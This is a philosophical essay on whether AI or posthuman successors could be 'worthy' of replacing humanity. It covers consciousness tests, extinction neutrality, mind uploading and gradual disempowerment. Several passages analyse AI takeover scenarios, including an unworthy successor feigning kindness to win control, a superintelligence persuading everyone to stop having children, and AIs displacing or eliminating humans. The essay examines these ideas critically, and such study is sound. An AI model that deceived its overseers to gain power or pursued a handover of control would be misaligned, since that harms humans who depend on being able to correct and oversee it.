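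### Three candidates

Consider three possible successors, each at least as capable as humanity.

- **The savant** is brilliant at everything from physics to composing symphonies, and it has read all our books. It experiences nothing.
- **The bliss machine** is conscious and clever enough to defend itself. It feels one intense, unchanging pleasure and wants only for that to continue.
- **The digital society** consists of billions of conscious digital persons who differ from one another, argue, make art and remember humanity with affection.

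The table shows how they do against each set of conditions.

| Conditions | The savant | The bliss machine | The digital society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella: consciousness and continued growth | Fails on consciousness | Fails on growth | Passes if it surpasses us and keeps developing |
| Alexander: consciousness, individuals, culture and curiosity, no force | Fails on consciousness | Fails on culture and curiosity, and isn't a society of individuals | Passes if it didn't take over by force |
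| Christiano: better than the 90/10 gamble | Depends on its goals | Fails, because its only goal is its own pleasure | Passes if its plans are good enough |
| Lavazza and Vilaça: conscious or rational, and humanity is already doomed | Acceptable as a partial rescue | Meets the minimum but preserves almost nothing of us | The best of the three |

If humanity isn't doomed, all three fail Lavazza and Vilaça's test.

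The savant shows why Faggella needs consciousness as a separate requirement. It beats all of humanity at everything he lists, so it would be a worthy successor if moral value followed from ability. It also meets the standard of the AI researcher in New York, since it has learned from more human writing than any person could read. By that standard, the human spirit could live on without anybody feeling anything.

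But the savant could do well on Christiano's test. If it wanted to fill the galaxy with flourishing people and then switch itself off, giving it control might be an excellent idea, even though nothing would ever be good or bad for the savant itself. Faggella and Alexander seem to be concerned with who finally inhabits the universe, so they could accept the savant creating those people and still reject it as humanity's successor.

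The bliss machine is harder to reject than it looks. It isn't bored, because it feels only bliss, and on the total view a strong enough pleasure would make it better than any number of interesting lives. It would also pass a test that required only consciousness. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* gives the cosmologist's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside," although Rees also hopes for a future much more diverse than ours, which would exclude the bliss machine. People who reject the machine have to hold that discovery and variety matter apart from how pleasant a life feels. That seems right to readers who agree with Alexander's happy story, but a strict hedonist would call it a prejudice.

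Faggella might not be satisfied with the digital society, even though it looks like the easy case. If its members decided after a few thousand years that they liked their culture as it was and wanted no more radical change, they would be roughly where we are now, a happy torch that could give way to a better one. By Faggella's reasoning, they ought to start looking for a successor too. His two traits also don't require them to remember us. Alexander's rule about force depends on their history, so a society with the same art, friendships and monuments would fail if it had begun by killing everyone.

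### Telling whether a machine is conscious

Faggella and Alexander both insist that a successor be conscious, but nobody can yet verify consciousness in a machine. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test that Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed in 2017. An examiner asks a machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. The reasoning is that a machine would struggle with these ideas if it had never experienced anything.

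Human writing is full of descriptions of consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that advanced language models could easily pass a test that looks for such descriptions unless developers restricted what the models learned. In The Trajectory's *Susan Schneider*, Schneider warns that fluent chatbots can convincingly imitate consciousness without being conscious.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose we start out 50% sure that a machine is conscious, and a conscious machine would pass 95% of the time. If an unconscious machine that had read our books would pass 90% of the time, then after a pass the probability of consciousness is

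(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

so the test has told us almost nothing. If the developers kept all talk of consciousness out of the training data, and an unconscious machine would then pass only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 95%. That would be impressive, but the machine that passed would know nothing about human inner life. Anyone who then taught it about us would have to hope that the result still held.

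Faggella told Koetsier that connecting AI more closely to human neurons might be one way to make sure it is in some degree conscious. This would at least start from something we know can feel. But if a person's brain were joined to a vast machine, the machine might do nearly all the thinking while only the brain had experiences, and the person's reports couldn't settle whether the machine felt anything.

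Alexander considers the possibility that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing. In that case we would be lucky, because anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious. He also considers that only a tiny subset of useful ways of processing information might produce consciousness. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and today's AIs have nothing like them.

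### A handover nobody could undo

If we keep control, we can still hand the world over later to an AI we discover is worthy. Handing it over is irreversible, even if the AI turns out to be unworthy, and there may be nobody left to find that out.

Faggella agrees that haste would be foolish. He told Koetsier that a worthy successor won't come automatically from running the first thing that resembles strong AI on a huge number of chips. He wants enough international coordination to avoid an arms race. His caution separates him from accelerationists, and it makes sense for anyone who wants a worthy successor.

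It fits badly with his forecast, though. If humanity fades out soon after AGI arrives and has little control over the process, we would have to determine whether AGI was worthy before building it, when there would be nothing to test. The coordination he wants would therefore need to be strong enough to keep people from building AGI until they understood much more about consciousness.

Faggella's second trait causes another problem. A worthy successor has to keep evolving, so the being we approve won't be the one in charge a thousand years later. It might decide that consciousness uses too many resources and remove it, or lose it through competition, as Moravec's warning about long-run survival suggests. Guaranteeing that it would remain conscious would require limiting its growth, which Faggella wants to avoid.

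An essay from the research group Forethought offers a reply for people who would hand control to AIs that pursue the good. The reply is that human values will also change dramatically over long periods, so keeping humans in charge won't preserve today's values, and a handover only has to turn out better than that. This is fair but incomplete, because human values change slowly enough for people to notice and object, and each generation can undo some of what the last one did. Forethought also suggests a bargain in which current values govern the region of space around us and AIs use distant places to produce as much value as possible. Mistakes would then do us less harm, provided the AIs kept to the bargain.

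### Who gets to judge

The people deciding whether a successor is worthy would be deciding for everyone, including those who take no part in the debate. Lavazza and Vilaça see this difficulty and suggest letting an algorithm choose which human traits to pass on, since an emergency might leave no time for democratic procedures. But somebody would still have to tell the algorithm which traits are good. Lavazza and Vilaça also ask who should get a robot heir, since there probably won't be billions of them, and whether criminals should be left out.

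Faggella's answer is to make the question public. He expects what London Futurists describe as a "Political Singularity," when ordinary people realise that whether to create godlike AI, and on what conditions, matters more than any other political question. To help the discussion along, he has drawn a grid. Its columns show where people want to end up:

- preservation, with nothing that comes close to going beyond humanity
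- progression, with AI mostly as a tool and humans still at the core
- ascension, with intelligence rising far beyond us

The rows show three ways to get there: strict control, international collaboration or complete openness. Faggella told Koetsier that he favours collaborative ascension but thinks it may make sense to stay at collaborative progression for a while. He places the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is open to ascension eventually, at collaborative progression.

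The grid is useful for finding out what people want, and Faggella asks them to explain how they came to want it. But the grid doesn't cover what happens if most of them choose preservation. Faggella might regard that choice as a mistake, since he calls ascension "the great moral good" and in New York dismissed tying our moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes." He says most of the business leaders he interviews don't want to think about a posthuman future.

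Humans may also be unable to judge a successor well. Faggella expects a worthy successor to have experiences beyond human imagination, and Alexander allows that its art might be as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. We would then have trouble telling great art from noise. We could rely on signs we do understand, such as kindness to weaker beings, or take the successor's word for the rest, but an unworthy successor that wanted power would have good reason to give us the same signs and assurances.

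In an interview for The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation rather than a single entity. He treats AI as a set of tools that could help us think more clearly about what is good, and would have people use them to improve their judgment before deciding whether to give anything up. People would still have to be sure that the tools were making them wiser and not just persuading them to hand over control.

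## Why some hold that the species itself does not matter

Even if people found a successor they could trust, they would still have to decide whether the end of *Homo sapiens* would matter. Extinction neutrality is the view that it wouldn't matter in itself. Few philosophers defend the view under that name, but it fits closely with how several leading writers on existential risk use the word "humanity."

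### Three definitions

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*. A later version, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, covers "premature extinction" and the loss of potential for "desirable future development."

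Bostrom explains the choice in that later paper by arguing that nothing shows the biological idea of a species "tracks what we have reason to value." If we evolved or modified ourselves until we could no longer interbreed with today's humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe." Finneron-Burns also quotes the next line, where Bostrom adds that the change "might well be very desirable," depending on what we became.

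Bostrom still cares what humanity's successors are like. An AI that killed everyone and made paperclips might count as Earth-originating intelligent life, but it would end any hope of desirable development, so it would be an existential catastrophe. So would a future in which the few remaining humans lived in misery, even though the species would have survived.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues for a stronger version, in which effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. A footnote at the start of its estimate of how many future lives there could be defines "human" to include both *Homo sapiens* and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have." These descendants may belong to another species and needn't be biological.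 Including them greatly increases the estimate. According to figures the paper takes from Newberry, a civilisation spread across the Milky Way would contain 10³⁶ lives without digital people and 10⁴⁵ with them.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Ord says he doesn't think only humans count, but he focuses on them because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents," meaning beings that can act on a judgment about right and wrong, he wants "humanity" to include them. Dogs have moral status but presumably aren't moral agents.

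The definitions agree about the successors that most people would hope for, but they come apart in stranger cases.

| What exists after us | Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Greaves and MacAskill: descendants of comparable moral status | Ord: moral agents we give rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A species that we slowly evolve into | Counts | Counts if its moral status is comparable | Counts if its members are moral agents |
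| Conscious AIs that reason about right and wrong | Counts | Counts, if something we built is a descendant | Counts |
| A paperclip-making AI that feels nothing | May count, but the potential is lost | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count unless it responds to moral reasons |
| Blissful digital animals that can't think about morality | Counts only if they are intelligent | Counts if their moral status is comparable | Doesn't count |
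| A clever species that evolves from rats once we are gone | Counts, on the wording | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Bostrom later wrote that a substitute species such as the clever rats "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity." Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its 'descendants'" partly for this reason. But anyone who values happiness and science regardless of who has them should be as pleased to find them in rats as in machines. Convergence Analysis accepts a version of this argument, allowing that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all, because unrelated moral agents might make good use of the part of the universe we left empty.

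So the definitions still require descent from us, which neutrality can't easily justify. The best defence of this requirement is practical, since we can influence what our descendants are like but not what rats will be like millions of years from now.

### The argument for neutrality

These texts suggest an argument with four premises:

1. What makes a future worth having is wellbeing, moral agency, knowledge, art, friendship and similar goods.
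2. A being's species makes no difference in itself to whether it can have these goods.
3. Worthy successors would have them at least as fully as we do.
4. Nothing else of value would disappear with *Homo sapiens*.

Therefore, once such successors exist, the end of *Homo sapiens* is no further loss, beyond any harm done in bringing it about.

Finneron-Burns's example of a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason supports the first premise. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but most of what people hope for in the future would be gone. Ord expresses the same thought when he says he loves humanity for "our capacity to flourish," and not because we are *Homo sapiens*. Adam Kirsch quotes this remark in his American Scholar essay *The End Is Only the Beginning*.

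However, the virus example shows only that the species isn't enough, not that it adds nothing. A car won't take you anywhere without an engine, but that doesn't mean you could do without the rest of the car.

The second premise depends on how we describe the goods. Friendship in general doesn't seem to require a human body, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness isn't essentially biological. But human friendship requires humans, and perhaps so does music written for human ears. Successors can carry on what we value if that is friendship and music in general, but not if part of it is the human kind, however good their own kind may be. The neutral view relies on the general descriptions, and it isn't obvious that those describe what most of us care about.

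Most opponents of neutrality will reject the fourth premise. Bostrom puts the burden of proof on them by saying there is no reason to suppose that the species corresponds to what we value. They also have to avoid the charge of speciesism, or giving a being's interests more weight merely because of its species. But the fact that wellbeing and knowledge matter doesn't show that the list of what matters is complete, so the fourth premise needs its own defence.

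The total view, which adds up wellbeing regardless of whose it is, is rarely neutral about whether humans survive. If there is room to spare, ten billion happy humans living alongside the successors raise the total. But if the successors could produce more wellbeing with the same resources, keeping the humans lowers it. The total view is neutral only when the gain and the loss are equal. Like the neutral view, it holds that the species has no value in itself, so any reason to keep humans or let them go has to come from something else.

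### The same descendants, by consent and by force

Suppose that over the next two centuries everyone comes to prefer digital children to biological ones, without being pressured. Digital descendants care for the last biological humans until they die of old age, then carry on their languages, arguments and unfinished research.

Someone who holds the coexistence view would feel a loss when the last biological human died, whereas someone neutral about extinction would say nothing had gone wrong.

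The species would end this way only if nearly everyone made the same choice. If one person in a thousand refused, eight million people would remain, far more than the highest estimate of the minimum viable population. *Homo sapiens* would survive, and someone neutral about extinction would not object to that either.

Unanimity is so unlikely that, if it occurred, we should ask how it came about. In the paper on superintelligence, Torres imagines an AI with a superhuman talent for social manipulation that persuades everyone to stop having children. Torres expects equivalence theorists to accept the result if the AI used genuinely good arguments and coerced nobody. People who are neutral about extinction need the same condition, but it might be hard to check, because someone a superintelligence has just persuaded is in a poor position to judge whether its arguments were good.

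Now suppose that the same digital people come into existence, with the same happy lives, after a machine kills all eight billion of us. The lasting state is the same as in the earlier case, so neutrality by itself gives no reason to prefer one case to the other. But a neutral person can still condemn the killing for the same reasons as anyone else.

Whether those reasons are strong enough depends on the person's other ethical views. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is at least 10²⁴ expected future beings. If each death counts as the loss of one whole life, eight billion deaths equal a loss of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of that future. On the total view, killing everyone would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of the future going well by more than about one in 125 trillion. Torres quotes a much more guarded statement of this sort from Yudkowsky, about what he would accept if sacrificing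 humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other.

This alarming result comes from the total view, not from neutrality about the species. Someone who cherished *Homo sapiens* and accepted the total view might also have to approve of killing seven billion people to make the survival of the other billion slightly more likely.

Greaves and MacAskill's case for putting the far future first doesn't rely on trades like this. It compares the best near-term benefits with far-future benefits that are "attainable without net near-future harm," so it never requires anyone to do harm on balance today. They add this restriction to make their proof work, not as a moral ban on such harm.

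### Whether the broad definition hides indifference

Torres argues that writers who use the broad definition mislead people. In Salon (2023), Torres wrote that "human extinction" means the end of our species to most of us, but something rather different to these writers. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* puts the charge more harshly, describing "two linguistic tricks." One is to define "humanity" so that it includes posthumans. The other is to claim to oppose human extinction while caring only about final extinction, in which we leave no successors. These tricks, it says, lead listeners to support a cause they would reject if they understood it. Truthdig adds that, on this view, our species is "as disposable as a placenta" once its successors are born.

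The two tricks are the same, because if "humanity" already includes our successors, the extinction of humanity is roughly what Torres means by final extinction.

The complaint has some force. Suppose a foundation raises money to "prevent human extinction" and spends it on making sure that any AI that replaces us will be conscious and kind. If such an AI then replaces us, the foundation could report complete success, but a donor who had wanted their great-grandchildren to be human would reasonably feel cheated.

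Defenders of the definition can answer that they have hidden nothing. Bostrom gives his reasons in the body of the paper, Ord explains what he means by "humanity," and Greaves and MacAskill say exactly whom they count. A writer trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to explain the part that readers would probably object to.

This is a good answer to the accusation of trickery, but people could still be confused. Greaves and MacAskill's footnote comes four pages after they first write about "humanity," and slogans and interviews have no footnotes. Usage within the field is also inconsistent. In an earlier IEET article, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper also describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled." The same article quotes a Cambridge research centre's website, which defines the term as a threat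 to "our entire species." Listeners can't be expected to distinguish the two senses if specialists move between them.

Bostrom's defenders can also say that a definition tied to the species has absurd results. If our descendants change slowly over 100,000 years, with every generation healthy and loved, *Homo sapiens* may no longer exist by then. It would be strange to call that a catastrophe comparable to an asteroid strike.

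That is right, but slow evolution justifies widening the definition only a little. One could count as human any population that *Homo sapiens* gradually turns into and still exclude AIs built in a laboratory. Including machines requires the further claim that only the goods matter, which Torres and others dispute.

Finally, accepting a broad definition doesn't mean wanting anyone to die. If we met intelligent aliens and decided to count them as "people," we wouldn't be hoping for the end of the people already here. Ord presents his definition as a way of taking more beings into account. Torres concedes that Ord never says our species should die out, but thinks his views lead to a world in which it almost certainly would.

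### When the definition changes what we should do

For many dangers, the choice of definition makes no difference. No machine could yet carry on without us, so an asteroid that killed every human would end humanity in both senses.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would add 0.3 future lives, using their low estimate of the size of the future. The same money spent on mosquito nets, which protect people from malaria, saves about 0.025 lives in the near term, so asteroid detection is 12 times as good. One can reach the low estimate without counting digital people, because it requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the solar system. On their most restricted estimate, which also leaves out digital people, the nets do more good.

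Pandemics are in the same position for now. If a digital society became able to maintain its own power stations, a virus that killed every biological human would no longer threaten humanity in the broad sense, though it would still be the worst massacre in history. A fund devoted strictly to preventing extinction in the broad sense would then no longer have a reason to pay for vaccines, but a fund for the survival of *Homo sapiens* still would.

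The definition matters most today in the case of AI takeover. Greaves and MacAskill describe an AI with an incentive to "eliminate or permanently suppress human beings," but they discuss it in a section on persistent states other than extinction. They reason that such an AI might populate other star systems with workers who might have moral status, in which case much would depend on how well those workers' lives went.

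They estimate at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction, or worse, over the coming century. On their main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety and policy does as much good as saving a trillion lives, compared with 300,000 lives for $100 spent on reducing asteroid risk. The broad definition doesn't make AI a low priority for them, but it can affect which work on AI should come first.

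Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that an AI will kill everyone and take over, and that half of the AIs that might do so would be worthy successors in every other respect. A donor can fund one of two projects. The control project would lower the chance of a takeover to 9%. The character project would leave it at 10% but raise the share of worthy successors from 50% to 70%.

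| Project funded | Chance that *Homo sapiens* dies out | Chance that humanity in the broad sense dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 5% |
| Control | 9% | 4.5% |
| Character | 10% | 3% |

A donor who wants to save the human species should fund work on controlling AI, while one who wants to save humanity in the broad sense should fund work on AI's character, even though that work doesn't make anyone alive today any safer.

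A neutral donor might still choose control because it prevents 80 million deaths in expectation (1% of eight billion). But with 10²⁴ future beings at stake, the character project's advantage of 1.5 percentage points comes to 1.5 × 10²² lives. A donor who chooses character therefore relies on the size of the future as well as on neutrality.

Finneron-Burns points out a more radical implication of the broad definition. *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly die out eventually. If only its capacities matter, then perhaps we should worry less about delaying extinction and more about having conscious superintelligence or uploading ready before it happens. Finneron-Burns doesn't endorse this and thinks that intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction. Supporters of the broad definition needn't endorse it either. As long as only humans can keep these capacities in existence,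 keeping humans alive is the surest way to preserve them, and rushing to build a replacement could destroy them.

### No reason to preserve, or a reason to end

Kirsch writes that transhumanists find the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "a wonderful prospect." Ord is his main example, but the lines he quotes from Ord don't go that far. Ord expects that reaching our full potential would probably involve being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today." He may well think this would be wonderful, but he could want transformed people to exist without wanting untransformed people to be gone.

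Suppose that, long after digital people have taken over, 50,000 biological humans live on an island. They are content, but they have so few children that their numbers are falling. Cheap childcare would reverse the decline. Someone who values the species has a reason to pay for it, just as people pay to save the white rhino. Someone who is neutral about the species has no such reason, but would gladly pay if the islanders wanted more children and couldn't afford them. Someone who thinks the world would be better without *Homo sapiens* has a reason to let the decline continue.

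Now suppose that the islanders are having plenty of children, but the island would be an excellent place for a computer that could run a billion more digital lives. Shiller's argument gives a reason to prefer the computer, though not to take the island by force. Neutrality gives no reason either way, so a neutral person's choice depends on their other beliefs. They will want the computer if they accept the total view, but will leave the islanders alone if they think the islanders have a right to their home.

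Torres argues in Truthdig that neutrality is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice." Torres thinks posthumans would find us superfluous and burdensome, and would have good reason to euthanise us. The equivalence holds for neutral people who also accept the total view and expect resources to be scarce, but not for neutral people in general. The successors Ord describes respond to moral reasons, and would hardly kill a whole population to free up a thousandth of their resources. If they did, many neutral people would say they weren't worthy successors.

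Torres has a stronger case about what neutral people would fail to protect. Suppose we were negotiating the terms of a handover. A neutral person could insist that nobody be killed, robbed or sterilised. Someone who holds the coexistence view would ask for that and also for a guarantee to the species, such as land that humans would keep however few of them were left to use it. The neutral person would have no reason to insist on that guarantee unless the people themselves wanted it.

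## Whether transforming humans counts as replacing them

Negotiating a handover assumes that humans and their successors are different people. Many transhumanists reject that assumption because they hope to become posthuman themselves. They usually want to live longer and better lives, according to the philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024). On this view, transformation is a way to save people, and Weir quotes Bostrom's point that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technology that might have made them posthuman.

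Transforming humans saves them only if they remain the same people afterward. If they don't, a world where everybody uploads is one where everybody dies and leaves a copy behind. Some people will also refuse to transform, and their future could be very different from that of the people who transform.

### Two copies of Dave

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes several ways to upload a mind. A destructive method might freeze the brain, slice it and record each layer. A nondestructive method would scan the brain and leave it functioning. A gradual method would replace the brain's parts over time.

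The nondestructive method leads to the duplication argument. In Chalmers's example, a scan leaves Dave's brain intact and a computer starts running a copy of his mind, which gives us BioDave and DigiDave. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person, and BioDave can be having lunch when DigiDave isn't. Torres imagines two copies of you, one in France and one in China. If both were you, you would be in two places at once, and if one died, you would be both alive and dead.

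BioDave has the better claim to be Dave, so DigiDave presumably isn't. It also seems strange that destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave, since DigiDave itself would not have changed. If destroying BioDave couldn't do that, Dave doesn't survive a destructive upload either.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accepts this conclusion. His *Mind uploading* (2014) replies to Chalmers, and Torres quotes him calling the procedure a "very technologically sophisticated" and expensive form of suicide. Schneider also called it suicide in an interview with Nautilus. Both doubt that an upload would be conscious. According to an IEET summary, Pigliucci gives four reasons for that doubt but only one main reason for thinking we wouldn't survive.

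Torres argues that uploaded minds can't be selves, because a program can have copies and a self can't. But if someone invented a machine that copied living bodies molecule by molecule, we would all become copyable and still be selves, so being copyable doesn't rule out being a self.

Someone could resist the duplication argument by holding that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. On this view, BioDave is Dave as long as BioDave exists, and DigiDave is Dave if BioDave doesn't. The drawback is that Dave's survival depends on what happens to somebody else's body.

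Parfit gives a more radical reply, that identity isn't what matters. Weir explains this by imagining your mind uploaded to two computers. Neither upload has a better claim to be you, and they can't both be you, so it seems neither is. But if one upload would have been as good as ordinary survival, adding a second can't make the result as bad as death. As Parfit asks, "how can a double success be a failure?" On his view, what matters is that somebody carries on your memories, plans and character, and two people can do this at once. Dave could then care about DigiDave's future much as he cares about his own, although Chalmers notes it would still be unclear which of them should get the house.

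### One neuron at a time

Suppose tiny robots attach themselves to Ana's roughly 86 billion neurons, learn what each one does and take over its function. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain every month for 100 months, which for Ana means about 330 neurons a second. Throughout the process, she keeps working and arguing with her sister, and notices nothing.

Ana surely survives the first month. If such a small change could kill her, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing all of us. Each month is much like the one before. If Ana is the same person at the end of every month as she was at its start, then the wholly artificial Ana is the person who began the process. Anyone who disagrees has to say which month she died in, then which day, and eventually which neuron's replacement killed her.

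Chalmers makes a similar argument about Ana's consciousness. If it vanished suddenly, its presence would depend on a single neuron or some even smaller part. If it faded, she might at some point see in black and white while insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. He finds both hard to believe, so he thinks she stays fully conscious.

Weir answers that a person could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive comparable injuries, but nobody could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, the robots do the neurons' work, but Weir replies that this helps only if doing the same work is enough to preserve the person, which is what Chalmers is trying to prove. Weir also cites two points from Corabi and Schneider. Ana's sister would be just as convinced by a perfect replica, so her confidence proves little. And even if somebody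 is conscious at every moment, it might be Ana at first and somebody new later.

These objections show that Ana might die, but not that she probably does. The critics who raise them still need to explain when she would die.

Replacing neurons gradually still doesn't solve the puzzle about copies. Suppose the robots keep the old neurons alive and reassemble them in a new body, much as Thomas Hobbes imagined someone rebuilding a ship from its discarded planks. There are now two Anas, one with an unbroken stream of experience and another with the brain she was born with. The table shows what three theories imply about Ana.

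| What makes someone the same person | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the brain running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain or body | Ana dies, though it is hard to say when | Ana dies | The biological one is Ana |
| Continuing memories and character, without branching | Ana survives | Ana survives | Neither is Ana |
| The closest continuation | Ana survives | Ana survives | The biological one is Ana |

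The answer that neither is Ana is bizarre, because it means a harmless scan could end her existence. Parfit accepts this answer and takes it to show how little identity matters.

Philosophers are divided on such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Of these, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload and would much prefer a gradual one.

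Weir argues that Parfit's view, which seems the most favorable to transhumanists, undermines their reasons for wanting to upload. They want to escape death and enjoy the posthuman future in person. If identity doesn't matter, their dread of death is largely a mistake, and they are left with only a modest interest in having somebody carry on their memories and plans. That interest shrinks as the connections get weaker.

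Suppose Ana spends a thousand years redesigning her mind. Chalmers would say that she can survive this if she changes gradually enough. On Parfit's view, the resulting person may matter to today's Ana little more than a stranger who has read her diary. If so, Ana is gradually replaced, though not on any particular day. Bostrom may be content with this. In a passage Weir quotes, he says that preserving personal identity "is not everything" and that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves flourished. That is a coherent goal, but it is much less than the personal survival that transhumanists usually promise.

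### The people who stay behind

Even if Ana survives, her sister may want nothing to do with the robots. Agar thinks radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. They would rule the rest of us in ways we couldn't understand, even if they were kind.

The transhumanist James Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, replies that glasses, vaccines and cochlear implants changed what bodies can do without creating a separate species. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy against ageing still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People also get enhancements one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate.

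This is convincing for implants and gene therapy, but less so for uploads who think a thousand times faster than their neighbours. Hughes also calls billionaires "dangerous, hostile posthumans" who already see their interests as separate from ours. If wealth can make people with ordinary brains see their interests that way, a vast difference in intelligence probably could too.

Torres goes further and argues that the coexistence view, on which humans live on beside posthumans, would collapse into replacement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

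1. Posthumans would run the world.
2. Unmodified humans would be useless to them.
3. Humans would keep using finite resources that posthumans could put to better use.
4. Posthumans wouldn't keep beings that were useless and in the way.

Torres doubts that *Homo sapiens* would last more than "a brief moment" after posthumans arrived, and calls the alternative "totally implausible." In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres says our species would "almost certainly" die out even if the AI companies built a superintelligence that did what they wanted.

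Posthumans would plausibly end up in charge. Hughes wants democracies to decide who gets enhanced and which machine minds become citizens, under what he calls a "conservative immigration policy." That might delay a posthuman takeover, but it is probably no more stable than Moravec's plan for humanity's retirement.

Whether humans would be useless depends on what posthumans want. People look after parents who will never work again, and they pay to keep tigers alive. Posthumans who used to be human would have unmodified relatives and old friends, so this reply works better for them than for AIs built from scratch. It gets weaker with time, though. Ana will want her sister to be safe, but after a thousand years of redesigning her mind she may feel nothing for her sister's distant descendants.

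Being valued by posthumans may not be enough to protect us, either. We value tigers, and only a few thousand are left in the wild. Posthumans might also be kind in ways we wouldn't welcome. If they pitied us, they might prefer that we had no more children. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways."

The point about resources is weakest in the future that Torres describes, where posthumans surround stars with swarms of solar collectors. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, or roughly one part in 2.2 billion, reach Earth. If posthumans left us all of that sunlight, they would lose the equivalent of one second of the Sun's output every 70 years. Leaving us Earth itself would be a bigger sacrifice, since it makes up about half the mass of the four inner planets, but there is plenty of material elsewhere.

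Posthumans who place no value on preserving humans may be unwilling to give up even a tiny share of their resources to do so. That share would also be much larger at first, because posthumans will need the same land and power stations as humans until they can build in space. Humans should therefore try to secure their share early, while they still have something to bargain with.

The remaining claim is that posthumans wouldn't keep us. Torres asks why they would if we were useless and in the way. One answer is that we would have a right to live, and rights matter most to people who are no use to anyone. Hardly anybody thinks a pensioner has to earn the right to stay alive. To get rid of humans who want to go on living and having children, posthumans would have to kill them, sterilise them or let them starve. Some posthumans might do this to increase total wellbeing, but others would refuse.

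The makers of an AI could also help preserve coexistence if they can give the AI a lasting concern for humans. This approach would help less with Ana, because nobody may make her love ordinary humans without her consent, and she could later remove that love. Torres is right that coexistence would take deliberate effort to maintain, but "almost certainly" is too strong because the conclusion depends on what posthumans would be willing to do.

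### Losing influence without anyone intending it

AI could also displace humans without anyone deciding to remove them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. People earn money by working, and firms make coffee because people can pay for it. If AIs do the work, people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to make things for them.

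Governments need people too, and soldiers and officials can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and are often less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes from AI companies. A government could tax those companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

None of this requires anyone to want to displace humans. A company that insists on human managers loses business to competitors that don't, and a country that keeps humans in command of its army worries about rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues write about AI, but uploads who worked faster and could copy themselves would put unmodified humans under the same pressure.

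This argument is better than Torres's in one respect, because it doesn't assume posthumans would be callous. Kind ones might spend money on humans and fall behind competitors who spent nothing. How far they fell behind would depend on how much they spent. A competitor can't gain much by saving one part in two billion, so this pressure would also be most dangerous early on, when supporting humans would take a larger share of resources.

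Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, when people who see themselves losing influence may organise, vote, strike or fight. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, because people also react to what they think is coming. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres likewise argues that people who imagine a peaceful handover to AI haven't thought about the transition, since almost nobody on Earth wants such a handover. If Torres is right, posthumans may struggle to gain control of the world, which makes the collapse argument less certain.

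Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think it would get harder. Governments could use AI to predict and stop protests, while AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Rising pay might also mislead workers about their position. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers could be doing unusually well shortly before they lost their leverage. Jedlička seems right about the early stages, when a strike could still shut down a country, but it is much less clear what a strike would achieve once nobody needed the strikers' labor.

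### Powerless but alive

Humans could lose influence without dying out. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where humans may be rich but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs might outbid humans for land and energy until food became unaffordable, and humans could die out without any AI attacking them.

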